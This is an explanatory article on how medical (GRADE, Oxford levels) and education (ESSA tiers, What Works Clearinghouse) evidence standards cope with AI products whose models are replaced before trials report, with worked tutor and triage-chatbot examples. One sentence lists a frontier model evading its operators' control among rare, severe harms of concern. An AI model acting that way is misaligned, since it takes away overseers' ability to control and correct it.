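# Grading safety and efficacy evidence when AI models change faster than trials

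## Why trial results arrive after the model has changed

Medicine and education use graded evidence standards to judge whether a drug or a reading program is safe and effective before it reaches patients or classrooms. These standards rank evidence by strength and state which grade a given decision requires. Randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people or sites to a product or a comparison by chance, usually rank near the top. AI products fit these standards poorly. A trial of a chatbot for students or doctors may run for a year, and by the time it reports, the developer has often replaced the chatbot's model, perhaps several times. The trial is then good evidence about a version that is no longer available.

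### What a randomized trial measures

Suppose a school district wants to know whether an AI tutor helps students pass a mathematics exam. It could decide by coin toss which students get the tutor. If it instead compared students who chose to use the tutor with those who didn't, the users would probably be more motivated and might have passed anyway. With random assignment, the two groups differ only by luck in motivation, prior skill, family income and even traits that nobody thought to measure. Any later gap in exam results comes from the tutor or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap luck would plausibly produce.

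Suppose 1,000 students take part, 500 in each group, and 300 pass with the tutor (60%) while 270 pass without it (54%). The effect size, meaning how much difference the product makes, is 6 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial, runs from about −0.1 to 12.1 points. The result is therefore compatible with a tutor that has no effect and with one that has twice the measured effect. With four times as many students and the same pass rates, the interval shrinks to roughly 2.9 to 9.1 points, which excludes zero.

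When a trial measures scores instead of passes, researchers often divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, so that readers can compare results across tests. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, with over 1,700 participants, in which an AI learning program raised junior-secondary students' mathematics results by 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

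When researchers can't assign an AI tutor at random, they can use quasi-experiments, which compare groups formed in other ways. They might compare schools that bought the tutor a year early with schools that waited, or students just above a cutoff score for admission with students just below it. Such studies can be persuasive, but they rest on an argument that the groups would have fared alike without the tutor, and people can dispute that argument in a way they can't dispute random assignment.

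Internal validity is the degree to which a study gives the right answer about its own participants. External validity is the degree to which that answer holds elsewhere, such as for other schools, other years or another version of the product. Randomization supports only internal validity. If the developer replaces the model after the trial, the answer stays correct for the old version, but how far it applies to the new one is unknown. Users of GRADE, the most common system in medicine for rating a body of evidence, call this kind of mismatch indirectness.

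### Efficacy claims and safety claims

An efficacy claim is that a product helps, for example that the tutor raises pass rates. A safety claim is that it does not cause a particular harm, such as making students worse at working unaided. One trial can provide evidence on both, though rarely equally well. A trial of a few thousand students will usually detect six extra passes per hundred, but a harm that affects one student in 50,000 will most likely not occur in it at all.

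A null result, where a trial finds no difference between the groups, counts against an efficacy claim but appears to support a safety claim. A small or sloppy trial can therefore make the same product look both useless and harmless, even though it has established neither.

The problem is worst for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The harms of most concern, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its operators' control, are rare and severe, and some involve a person or a model actively trying to cause them. Much of the evidence comes from model evaluations, which test what a model can do, or tends to do, on a set of prepared tasks. A developer may then assemble the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

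### The timing problem in figures

CGD, a development policy think tank, reviewed the main economics trial registries, where researchers announce studies before running them. AI-related trials are on track to make up one in five registrations in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. Of these trials, 741 had usable dates in the American Economic Association's registry, and their planned length averaged 11.3 months. That is more than three model generations, if a generation is the average time between flagship model announcements by the big laboratories.

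CGD counted any trial whose description mentions terms such as machine learning, chatbots or facial recognition, so not all of the 741 trials depend on a frontier model. The span covers only the planned fieldwork, but an RCT can take two years or more from planning to the final measurement.

Recent releases have come faster than CGD's average. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), FORSMILE's weekly Japanese digest of AI news. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks by Artificial Analysis' count (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). FORSMILE's December 6 issue lists new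 Gemini voice models but no newer flagship.

A trial of average length that began in early December 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were new, would have ended in mid-November 2026, the week GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

Not every release is a new generation, though. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Neon a score of 61 on an index, one point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon. The pace of releases is also uneven. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google had shipped four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days but had not yet released the flagship it had promised for June. A trial that started at the right moment in 2026 might have had Google's current flagship for months, but nobody planning a trial could have counted on that.

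Developers also retire old models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected the release and retirement dates of the 50 models that biomedical papers name most. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and withdrew it in October 2025; a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after the withdrawal. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and set its retirement for December 2026. Both models have about sixteen months between release and retirement, so an 11-month trial leaves only about five months for recruitment beforehand and peer review afterwards.

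A careful decision-maker would also rather not rely on one trial. Systematic reviews gather and weigh all the studies on a question, and *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* puts their average time from registration to publication at 67.3 weeks. If reviewers start when an average trial ends, they will publish more than two years after the first participant joined, even if the trial's results are published immediately.

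Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 medical papers on language models. The model tested in the median RCT was 21 months old at publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). In 62% of the RCTs, the developer had stopped updating the tested model's entire family.

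When Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked only at papers on model families still under development, RCTs lagged no further behind than other designs. They concluded that the lag comes from which models trialists choose, not from how long trials take. If they are right, much of the lag is avoidable, since a trial could commit to the newest model at registration or be designed so that the model can be replaced. But that comparison included only 22 RCTs. Developers can also abandon a model family while a trial of it is still running, so excluding abandoned families probably excludes many of the trials whose models became outdated. The choice of model surely explains some of the 21 months, but the data don't show how much.

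### The model, the users and the comparison group

A model can change during a trial, as well as after it or between trials. The people in both groups being compared can also change during the trial.

Commercial developers may update a model silently under an unchanged name, as Wolfrath and colleagues point out, or redirect requests to a different model. Researchers can also be unable to prevent a change that is announced. According to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026), Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Neon in the Gemini app when Neon came out, although Argon was only weeks old. A trial whose participants used Argon through the app would have become a trial of two models, regardless of its protocol.

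It is hard to predict from the size of a model update how much it will affect the relevance of a trial's results. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as incremental improvements that nonetheless took coding agents (programs that write and run code by themselves) from making frequent mistakes to being useful every day. A trial of coding agents from the summer before would have missed that change. Newer models are also not reliably better. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, later groups of models generally scored higher on average, but models from the same period differed so much that release date was a poor guide to clinical performance. The paper suggests that hospitals consider freezing the model version and testing again before any upgrade.

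People get better at using AI, and they change what they use it for. The clearest case comes from two experiments with experienced open-source programmers run by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the programmer could use AI. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In the second, which began in August 2025, programmers who returned from the first took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

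METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, which would be a reversal within a year, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Both of the later intervals include zero. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, some perhaps because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some took on different kinds of task once they had agents, or worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. The returning programmers had both newer tools and more practice, and the study design cannot separate the effects of the two.

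Participants in the comparison group can still use AI other than the product being tested, and AI use is growing quickly. In polls for NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of US adults who never use AI at work fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% that November, a shorter period than the average trial in CGD's count. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), which also counts private use, found that adoption among Americans aged 18 to 64 had risen 10 points in a year, to 54.6%.

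In the tutor example, suppose a third of the comparison students start using a free chatbot that is just as good. The comparison group's pass rate rises from 54% to 56%, and the measured effect shrinks from 6 points to 4, although the tutor is as helpful as before. The smaller effect may be the right number for a buyer, because it measures what the tutor adds to what students would have used anyway. CGD similarly questions whether farm-advice tools that economists build on top of an existing model will do better than the next general-purpose model.

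The same drift is more dangerous for a safety claim. If the tutor and the free chatbot both weaken students' ability to work alone, both groups get worse, and the trial understates the harm or misses it.

### The parts of a graded standard

A standard for AI products therefore needs four parts: a claim, its grade, the grade the decision requires, and a condition under which the claim's grade expires.

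The claim has to specify which version, in which configuration, does what for whom, and compared with what. Many papers fall well short of this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 18.4% of the full texts state when the tests took place. Half of the RCTs in the medical map by Bin Tareaf and colleagues do not identify the version they tested, a higher share than among preprints. When a trial does not identify the version, readers cannot tell whether its result still applies.

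The grade measures how well the evidence supports the claim, and the required grade depends on the stakes of the decision. Setting the required grade separately lets a district accept weak evidence for a pilot in two schools but reject the same evidence for a district-wide purchase.

Expiring evidence is a more urgent problem for AI than for drugs, because a drug's molecule does not change between one prescription and the next. A fixed shelf life would be crude, since a ranking of models may be outdated after a single new release, while a finding about students' trust in a tutor may last for years. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) separates a model's age from "claim currency", the extent to which a conclusion still has adequate support after the system has changed. He suggests reviewing the evidence when a major successor in the same family is released, the tested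 model is retired, its tools or the way requests reach it change materially, or a date set in advance arrives. Nobody has yet tested this proposal against real decisions. Of the 40 recent studies Iacono selected for an audit, 35 included a model family that already had a successor by the time of publication, and only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on one.

For the imaginary tutor, with the larger trial of 4,000 students behind it, two entries might look like this:

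| Part | Efficacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3 raises exam pass rates over ordinary teaching | Version 3 does not lower students' scores on unaided work |
| Grade | Strong: one large, well-run RCT | Weak: teachers' reports from one term |
| Required grade | Strong for purchase across the district | Weak for a two-school pilot, strong for the district |
| Expires when | The developer replaces the model, or after two school years | The developer replaces the model or changes when the tutor reveals answers, or after one school year |

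Given these entries, the district may run its pilot but not yet buy the tutor, however good the exam results are. If version 4 arrives in the spring, the grade expires, but the trial results are still correct for version 3. A modest test of version 4 on the kinds of problem where the tutor could most easily have got worse may be enough to restore the grade.

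## How medicine grades a body of evidence

Medicine's early graded standards ranked studies by their design. A group in Oxford drew up a well-known example in 1998, later revised as the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Levels of Evidence* (2009). For questions about treatment, it ranks systematic reviews of RCTs whose results agree highest, followed by single RCTs with narrow confidence intervals. Next come cohort studies, which follow people who did and did not receive a treatment, and case-control studies, which look back at the histories of people who did and did not fall ill. Case series, which describe patients without a proper comparison group, are at level 4. Expert opinion without critical appraisal is at level 5, along with arguments from physiology, laboratory research or "first principles".

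In the 2009 version, the level of evidence largely determined the grade of the recommendation. Consistent level 1 studies received a grade A. The grade fell to B if a doctor applied them to a situation that differed from the one studied in a way that might matter clinically.

Ranking studies by design has limits because design alone does not determine whether a result is right. A careless RCT can mislead more than a careful cohort study. The Oxford group made exceptions for some of these cases, such as moving an RCT that lost track of more than a fifth of its participants down to level 2b. But a trial can also be reliable on one outcome and unreliable on another. If patients and doctors know who received the drug, the count of deaths is probably still accurate, while patients' reports of pain may not be.

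GRADE users rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately, across all the relevant studies. In *GRADE*, Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) used hormone replacement therapy to show what happens when guideline writers neglect the quality of evidence. Doctors had encouraged women to take hormones after menopause, partly because observational studies linked the hormones with less heart disease, but large RCTs later found no such protection.

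The Oxford group has since moved some way towards GRADE. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, 2011) lets users lower a study's level for problems such as imprecision or indirectness and raise it for a large effect. Howick, Chalmers and colleagues point out in *The 2011 Oxford CEBM Evidence Levels of Evidence (Introductory Document)* (2011) that a doctor can use the table of levels even when there is no systematic review.

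### Reasons to lower a rating

A GRADE assessment starts from a question that specifies the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). Assessors then rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Over two decades, GRADE guidance grew into a large and sometimes inconsistent literature. In 2025 a group led by Gordon Guyatt, one of the system's originators, published a shorter version, Core GRADE, as seven papers in the BMJ. The GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed Core GRADE.

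Evidence from RCTs starts with a high rating, while evidence from non-randomized studies starts with a low one because the groups may differ in ways that no statistical adjustment removes. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating.

Risk of bias concerns flaws in how researchers ran a study. For example, the staff enrolling patients could foresee the next treatment assignment, or many participants dropped out. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia in which the estimated reduction in hospital stay was 4.4 days in the trials at high risk of bias but only 1.0 day in those at low risk. The low-risk trials carried 69% of the statistical weight, so the reviewers relied on them alone and did not lower the rating. If the high-risk trials had carried most of the weight, the reviewers would normally have pooled all the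 trials and lowered the rating.

Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between studies. If a chatbot helps nurses but not doctors, and that difference explains why trials disagree, reviewers rate the evidence for each group separately. But they need to be wary of such explanations, because anyone who compares enough subgroups will find a difference. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) advises them to check, among other things, whether researchers predicted the difference and its direction, and whether the comparison was within trials or between them.

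Reviewers judge imprecision by where the confidence interval lies relative to a threshold, such as no effect or the smallest benefit worth having. The interval for the tutor trial with 1,000 students just crosses zero, so reviewers who chose zero as their threshold would usually lower the rating. Reviewers usually lower a rating by two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

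Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. One group of researchers traced 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency judged 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Among the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 of 51 trials apparently positive, while the FDA counted 38 of 74. Reviewers can rarely see which studies are missing, so Guyatt and colleagues suggest suspecting publication bias when all the available studies are small and industry funded most of them.

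The remaining reason is indirectness, the mismatch that matters most for AI products. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can arise in the population, intervention, comparator or outcome. A difference in age, for example, seldom justifies a lower rating, because relative effects are usually similar in older and younger patients. Differences in the intervention justify a lower rating more often, and surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the outcome that matters, do so more often still.

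In the paper's most instructive case, the virus changed after the trials. RCTs in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized it much less well. The quality of the original RCTs had not changed, but the WHO panel concluded that they were now only very indirect evidence. It recommended strongly against the drugs, even though no trial had tested them against omicron.

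### Reasons to raise a rating

Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-conducted observational studies, most commonly because the effect is large. They consider adding one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk fivefold, because hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. In a review of observational studies, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, an effect that would justify one extra level.

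Another reason is a dose-response gradient, where larger doses go with larger effects. A gradient can mislead when something else causes the effect. For example, several studies found higher rates of pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause.

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* also lists confounding that makes an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose doctors give a chatbot mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still do better than the rest. The difference in health cannot explain the benefit and probably made it look smaller. The Core GRADE papers drop this reason and keep the other two.

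Some harms can be measured without a comparison group. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and bowel perforation in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. People who don't have a colonoscopy almost never suffer these injuries in a given month, so Guyatt and colleagues consider the estimates as trustworthy as those from a rigorous RCT. A few AI harms are similar. Only a chatbot's users can receive an invented drug dose from it, so a large sample of conversations could show how often that happens, but not how many more people take a wrong dose because of the chatbot, since patients without one make that mistake too.

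### Certainty and the strength of a recommendation

GRADE users judge the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. According to *Core GRADE 7* (2025), a recommendation should be strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditional when the balance is less clear. High or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, but the factors in *Core GRADE 7* also include patients' values and, for decisions about whole populations, cost, feasibility and equity.

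The strength of a recommendation doesn't always match the certainty of the evidence. In a trial with more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden, an invitation to colonoscopy screening reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, or about two fewer cases per 1,000 people over ten years. Someone could be certain of that figure and still reasonably decline the procedure. In the omicron decision, the evidence was very indirect, but the panel saw little to lose by abandoning drugs that had probably stopped working.

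Guideline panels are supposed to make strong recommendations sparingly when confidence in the evidence is low. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for software that these panels use, describes five situations that may justify one. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong.

### Rating a chatbot whose model has changed twice

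Suppose a hospital group runs a trial of a chatbot that advises people with new symptoms whether to wait, see a family doctor or go to an emergency department. It randomly assigns 3,000 patients to have access to the chatbot and 3,000 to usual care. Doctors who don't know which patients had the chatbot judge whether emergency visits were necessary. Over six months, 15% of the chatbot group and 20% of the usual-care group make an unnecessary visit. Nine patients with the chatbot and eight without it receive late treatment for a serious illness. The developer has since replaced the model twice, and the hospitals must decide whether to offer version 3.

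Before the trial, the hospitals decided that the smallest worthwhile reduction in unnecessary visits was 2 percentage points, and that a change of 2 cases per 1,000 in late treatment would be important. The interval for unnecessary visits runs from 3.1 to 6.9 percentage points fewer, so all of it exceeds the threshold. The interval for late treatment runs from about 2.4 fewer to 3.0 more cases per 1,000, so it includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

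| | Unnecessary visits (efficacy) | Late treatment (safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change (only one trial) | No change (only one trial) |
| Imprecision | No change | Down two levels |
| Publication bias | None suspected | None suspected |
| Certainty for version 1 | High | Low |
| Indirectness for version 3 | Down one or two levels | Down at least one level |
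| Certainty for version 3 | Moderate or low | Very low |

The evidence for the two versions differs only in its indirectness. The hospitals have no reason to trust the randomization, the follow-up or the arithmetic any less.

Core GRADE has no fixed rule for whether to lower certainty by one level or two, so raters must judge how likely it is that the effect differs substantially. It also has no rule for how fast a result ages. The months since the trial and the number of replacements since then affect the rating only through someone's judgment about what changed. Continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear, have improved so quickly that guideline panels face the same problem. According to Guyatt and colleagues, the panels have balanced excluding studies of obsolete devices against including them at lower certainty.

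A fixed penalty for each new model would not work well on a scale with four levels. If each replacement lowered the rating by one level, evidence from a perfect trial would drop from high to very low after three replacements, which could take less than a year. With no penalty, the evidence would stay rated high forever. Two competent panels could follow the guidance and rate the efficacy evidence for version 3 differently, one as moderate and the other as low.

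A mismatch may not weaken the evidence if reviewers know which way it biases the result. In trials comparing sunitinib with interferon-alfa for kidney cancer, patients who got worse on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib. Sunitinib still did better, and its advantage would only have been larger without the switching, so reviewers did not need to lower the rating.

We cannot argue in the same way that version 3 is a better model and so must help at least as much. A model that is better in general may also have become more reassuring, which would prevent even more unnecessary visits but delay more of the necessary ones. Its efficacy would then improve while its safety got worse.

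If the trial had covered two versions, with enough patients on each, the hospitals could have compared the two versions' effects. Without such data, the judgment rests on mechanistic reasoning. Guyatt and colleagues make the same point about indirectness in general, and call such reasoning "less secure".

### The dispute over mechanistic evidence

Evidence of a mechanism, such as a laboratory finding that an antibody binds to a virus, is about how a treatment produces its effect. The 2009 Oxford table ranked this evidence at the bottom, alongside unsupported opinion, which some philosophers of medicine think was a mistake.

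In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires establishing both that it makes a difference to the outcome and that some mechanism connects the two. This is known as the Russo-Williamson thesis. Williamson and others later formed a group called EBM+, which wants reviewers to search for and grade evidence of mechanisms alongside trials, and has published procedures for doing so.

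A deliberately provocative trial by Leonard Leibovici, published in the BMJ in 2001, shows why trials may not be enough. Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections into two groups and arranged for someone to pray for one group, years after the patients had left the hospital. That group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Almost nobody concludes that prayer works backwards in time, because there is no plausible mechanism. Defenders of mechanistic evidence say that doctors already rely on it in this way and should do so openly.

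Critics answer with cases in which a convincing mechanism misled doctors. For decades, childcare manuals told parents to lay babies on their fronts because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. The odds ratio of 4.46 shows how dangerous that advice was. Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats seemed sure to save lives after a heart attack, until a trial called CAST found that they increased deaths. Guyatt and colleagues add the enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin early in the pandemic. Critics also point out that doctors used aspirin and anesthetics successfully long before anyone could explain how they worked. Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, though this makes the thesis much less demanding.

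The two sides are closer than they appear. Jeremy Howick, who led the introduction to the 2011 Oxford levels and has collected many of the cases where mechanistic reasoning misled, accepts such reasoning when good evidence supports each step and the reasoner has considered competing mechanisms. GRADE users also have to reason about mechanisms when they judge indirectness. But Core GRADE has no way to grade that reasoning, and on this point the EBM+ group has the better argument.

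The pandemic cases also suggest that mechanistic evidence usually deserves more trust when it indicates that an effect has gone than when it indicates that the effect remains. Hydroxychloroquine blocked the virus in some laboratory cells, but to help a patient it also had to reach the right tissue at a safe dose and in time. The antibodies bound poorly to omicron in the laboratory, and failure at that one step was enough to make a benefit unlikely. Similarly, if version 3 of the chatbot no longer sends people with crushing chest pain to an emergency department, the hospitals can withdraw it without a new trial. Matching version 1's advice on every test case would be reassuring, but patients might still trust version 3 less and ignore it.

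### The evidence behind cleared AI devices

A debate about whether evidence is moderate or low assumes that someone has run a sound trial, which is rare for AI medical devices. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for each device's name together with terms such as mortality and readmission. They also took trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries and looked for papers reporting those trials.

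Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results in the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centered, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

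Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, under which a manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may have had little clinical testing, so the same gap in evidence can carry over from one device to the next.

The figures cover only public evidence, and manufacturers may have done more testing than they disclosed. Some FDA summaries were not fully accessible, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not search systematically for unregistered studies. A trial that a hospital began after clearance would probably not appear in the FDA's summary, though the PubMed search might have found it. The count of 34 trials is slightly high, because the paper's table classes four of them as retrospective. The paper also did not compare these devices with devices that don't use AI, which may have similar gaps. Not every device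 needs a trial with deaths as its outcome. Software that measures an organ on a scan, for example, may only need to be tested for accuracy.

Other counts show the same pattern. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Public documents described a study for 368 of them, and six of those studies were RCTs. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 8.6% of device applications reported a formal clinical trial and 22.8% reported no clinical testing.

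Abulibdeh and colleagues propose prospective studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance and outcome trials of at least 2,000 people afterwards. Because versions change, they also want strict version records, change plans agreed in advance and triggers for new testing. They justify 500 partly by pointing out that most existing trials are smaller, but that does not show that 500 is enough. The right number depends on how common the outcome is. In the chatbot example, a trial would need about 17,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in late treatment.

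## How education grades evidence for teaching tools

Schools, like hospitals, often buy products that nobody has tested in a sound trial, and American education law has a grade for such products. The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main federal law on schools since 2015, sorts evidence into four tiers. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, evidence for a program is strong if it comes from at least one experiment, moderate if it comes from a quasi-experiment, and promising if it comes from a correlational study, which checks whether students who use the program also do better. The fourth tier requires only a rationale drawn from research and "ongoing efforts to examine the effects".

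The law calls programs on all four tiers "evidence-based". A company can therefore use the same word for a tutor that did well in a large RCT and for one that nobody has tested.

### What each tier requires

The statute requires studies to be well designed but does not define good design. The Education Department supplies the details in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions that apply to all Department programs*. For a single study, the main conditions are these:

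| Tier | Design | Review standard | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Strong | Experiment | Meets the federal standards without reservations | At least 350 people at more than one site, overlapping with the intended population and setting |
| 2: Moderate | Experiment or quasi-experiment | Meets them with or without reservations | At least 350 people at more than one site, overlapping with the intended population or setting |
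| 3: Promising | As Tier 2, or a correlational study with statistical controls | None | No minimum |
| 4: Demonstrates a rationale | No study of the product; a logic model supported by research | None | None |

For the top three tiers, the study must also find a statistically significant benefit on a relevant outcome and no overriding significant harm on any relevant outcome. Several studies of the same program can be combined to meet the 350-person minimum. The Department counts comparisons of people just above and below a cutoff score as experiments, though many researchers class them as quasi-experiments.

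A flawed study can still earn a lower tier. In the American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Criteria* (2019), an experiment that loses too many participants drops to Tier 2, and a quasi-experiment whose groups did not start out alike drops to Tier 3. The Sierra Leone trial was large enough for Tier 1, but under the overlap rule it would probably not be Tier 1 evidence for a school in Ohio.

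The threshold of 350 students excludes the smallest studies, but it is low for detecting a modest effect. In the tutor example, even the trial of 1,000 students would not qualify, because its confidence interval includes zero. A simple trial of 350 students would have to measure a gap of more than 10 points to reach significance. If the true effect is 6 points, every trial of that size that earns Tier 1 will exaggerate it. Adjusting for students' earlier scores can make a small trial more sensitive, but it doesn't eliminate the exaggeration.

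The tiers matter most when a school wants federal money. Under the statute, one set of school-improvement funds can pay only for programs on Tiers 1 to 3. In competitive grants, the U.S. Department of Education may give preference to applications with strong, moderate or promising evidence, and the rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, does not list Tier 4. The Department's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) explains that some other funding programs require evidence-based spending while others only encourage it. Tier 4 evidence is enough where the general definition of "evidence-based" applies.

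### The What Works Clearinghouse after the 2025 cuts

The "federal standards" in the table come from the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the Education Department's research arm. The Clearinghouse publishes practice guides, which recommend teaching methods, and intervention reports, which weigh the studies of one program. A program can qualify for any of the top three tiers based on either type of publication. It can also qualify for Tier 1 or 2 based on a single study if the Clearinghouse has reviewed the study, or if the Department assesses it using the Clearinghouse's handbook.

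In February 2025 the Trump administration canceled 89 Education Department contracts worth nearly $900 million, most of them apparently from IES, according to Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025). Education Next noted in *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the “What Works Clearinghouse”* that the Clearinghouse's contracts were among them, but doubted that many educators would miss the Clearinghouse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted 108 canceled IES contracts. GAO also found, in *Institute of Education Sciences* (December 1, 2026), that IES had gone from 192 staff to 22. IES has since hired at least nine people, most of whom it had laid off, and reinstated some contracts, but it still has no strategic vision or workforce plan.

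Money is not the main constraint. Sawchuk and Stone (2026) reported in *Will the Ed. Dept. Act on Recommendations to Overhaul Its Research Arm?* that Congress cut only $28 million from the institute's $793 million budget. They also described a February 2026 report by Amber Northern, a Department adviser who wants the Clearinghouse to focus on practice guides instead of reviewing single studies. Education Secretary Linda McMahon did not commit to the plan.

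The Clearinghouse keeps its place in the regulation, but it is unclear how much reviewing it can still do. Northern's plan might suit teachers, who have more use for advice on teaching reading than for a verdict on one trial. It would suit new AI products less well because practice guides typically cover broad topics such as reading interventions. A company with a good trial of its AI tutor would need Department staff to assess the trial instead.

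Fewer reviews would also weaken the Department's check for overriding harms. When it checks a study, the Department only has to consider that study and any Clearinghouse report on the same program. If another team finds that the program harms students but the Clearinghouse never writes a report, the first study can still earn Tier 1.

### What Tier 4 guarantees

The U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 4*, a brief on educational technology, describes an imaginary district that wants to strengthen children's "science identity", roughly how much they see themselves as people who do science. Teachers like a new app, but the district finds no rigorous evidence about its effects. It does find early research linking science identity with students' later paths in science. The district works with outside evaluators to draw up a logic model and plan a pilot in four classrooms. For eight weeks, 100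 students use the app three times a week, and they and their teachers fill in questionnaires before and after.

The research in this example suggests that science identity is worth having, but gives no reason to think that this app produces it. The pilot has no comparison group, so when scores rise, the district can't tell whether the cause was the app, eight more weeks of science lessons or the attention of the evaluators. A tool can meet Tier 4 without having helped any students, as long as someone has written down how it should work, found related research and started to examine its effects.

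The study also doesn't have to finish, because the statute requires "ongoing efforts" but sets no deadline, minimum design or duty to publish. A district could arguably qualify for years by repeating the same questionnaire. If it stopped examining the tool, it would no longer meet the definition, but the definition makes nobody responsible for checking. A disappointing result would not clearly end the tool's eligibility, because the rationale can rest on other research. For competitive grants, the regulation's definition of "demonstrates a rationale" requires a logic model and citations of high-quality research, but no ongoing study.

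A tier rating also doesn't expire when the tool changes. The regulation lists which editions of the Clearinghouse's handbook reviewers may have used, from 2.1 to 5.0, but it has no rule about which version of the product they reviewed. If a trial of version 3 earned the imaginary tutor Tier 1, the company could keep citing that trial for version 4.

An update harms the plan for better evidence more than it harms a Tier 4 claim, since a rationale such as "students learn from prompt feedback" is not about any particular model. In the U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 3*, the same district follows its pilot with a 12-week correlational study of 100 students in two schools, who choose whether to use the app. The two studies take 20 weeks of classroom use in total, whereas model generations lasted less than four months on average in CGD's figures. If the app ran on a frontier model, the pilot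 and the follow-up would probably test different models. Even then, the district would have only Tier 3 evidence, and its administrators sensibly ask for Tier 1 or 2 evidence before they buy the app for every school.

### How current tools score

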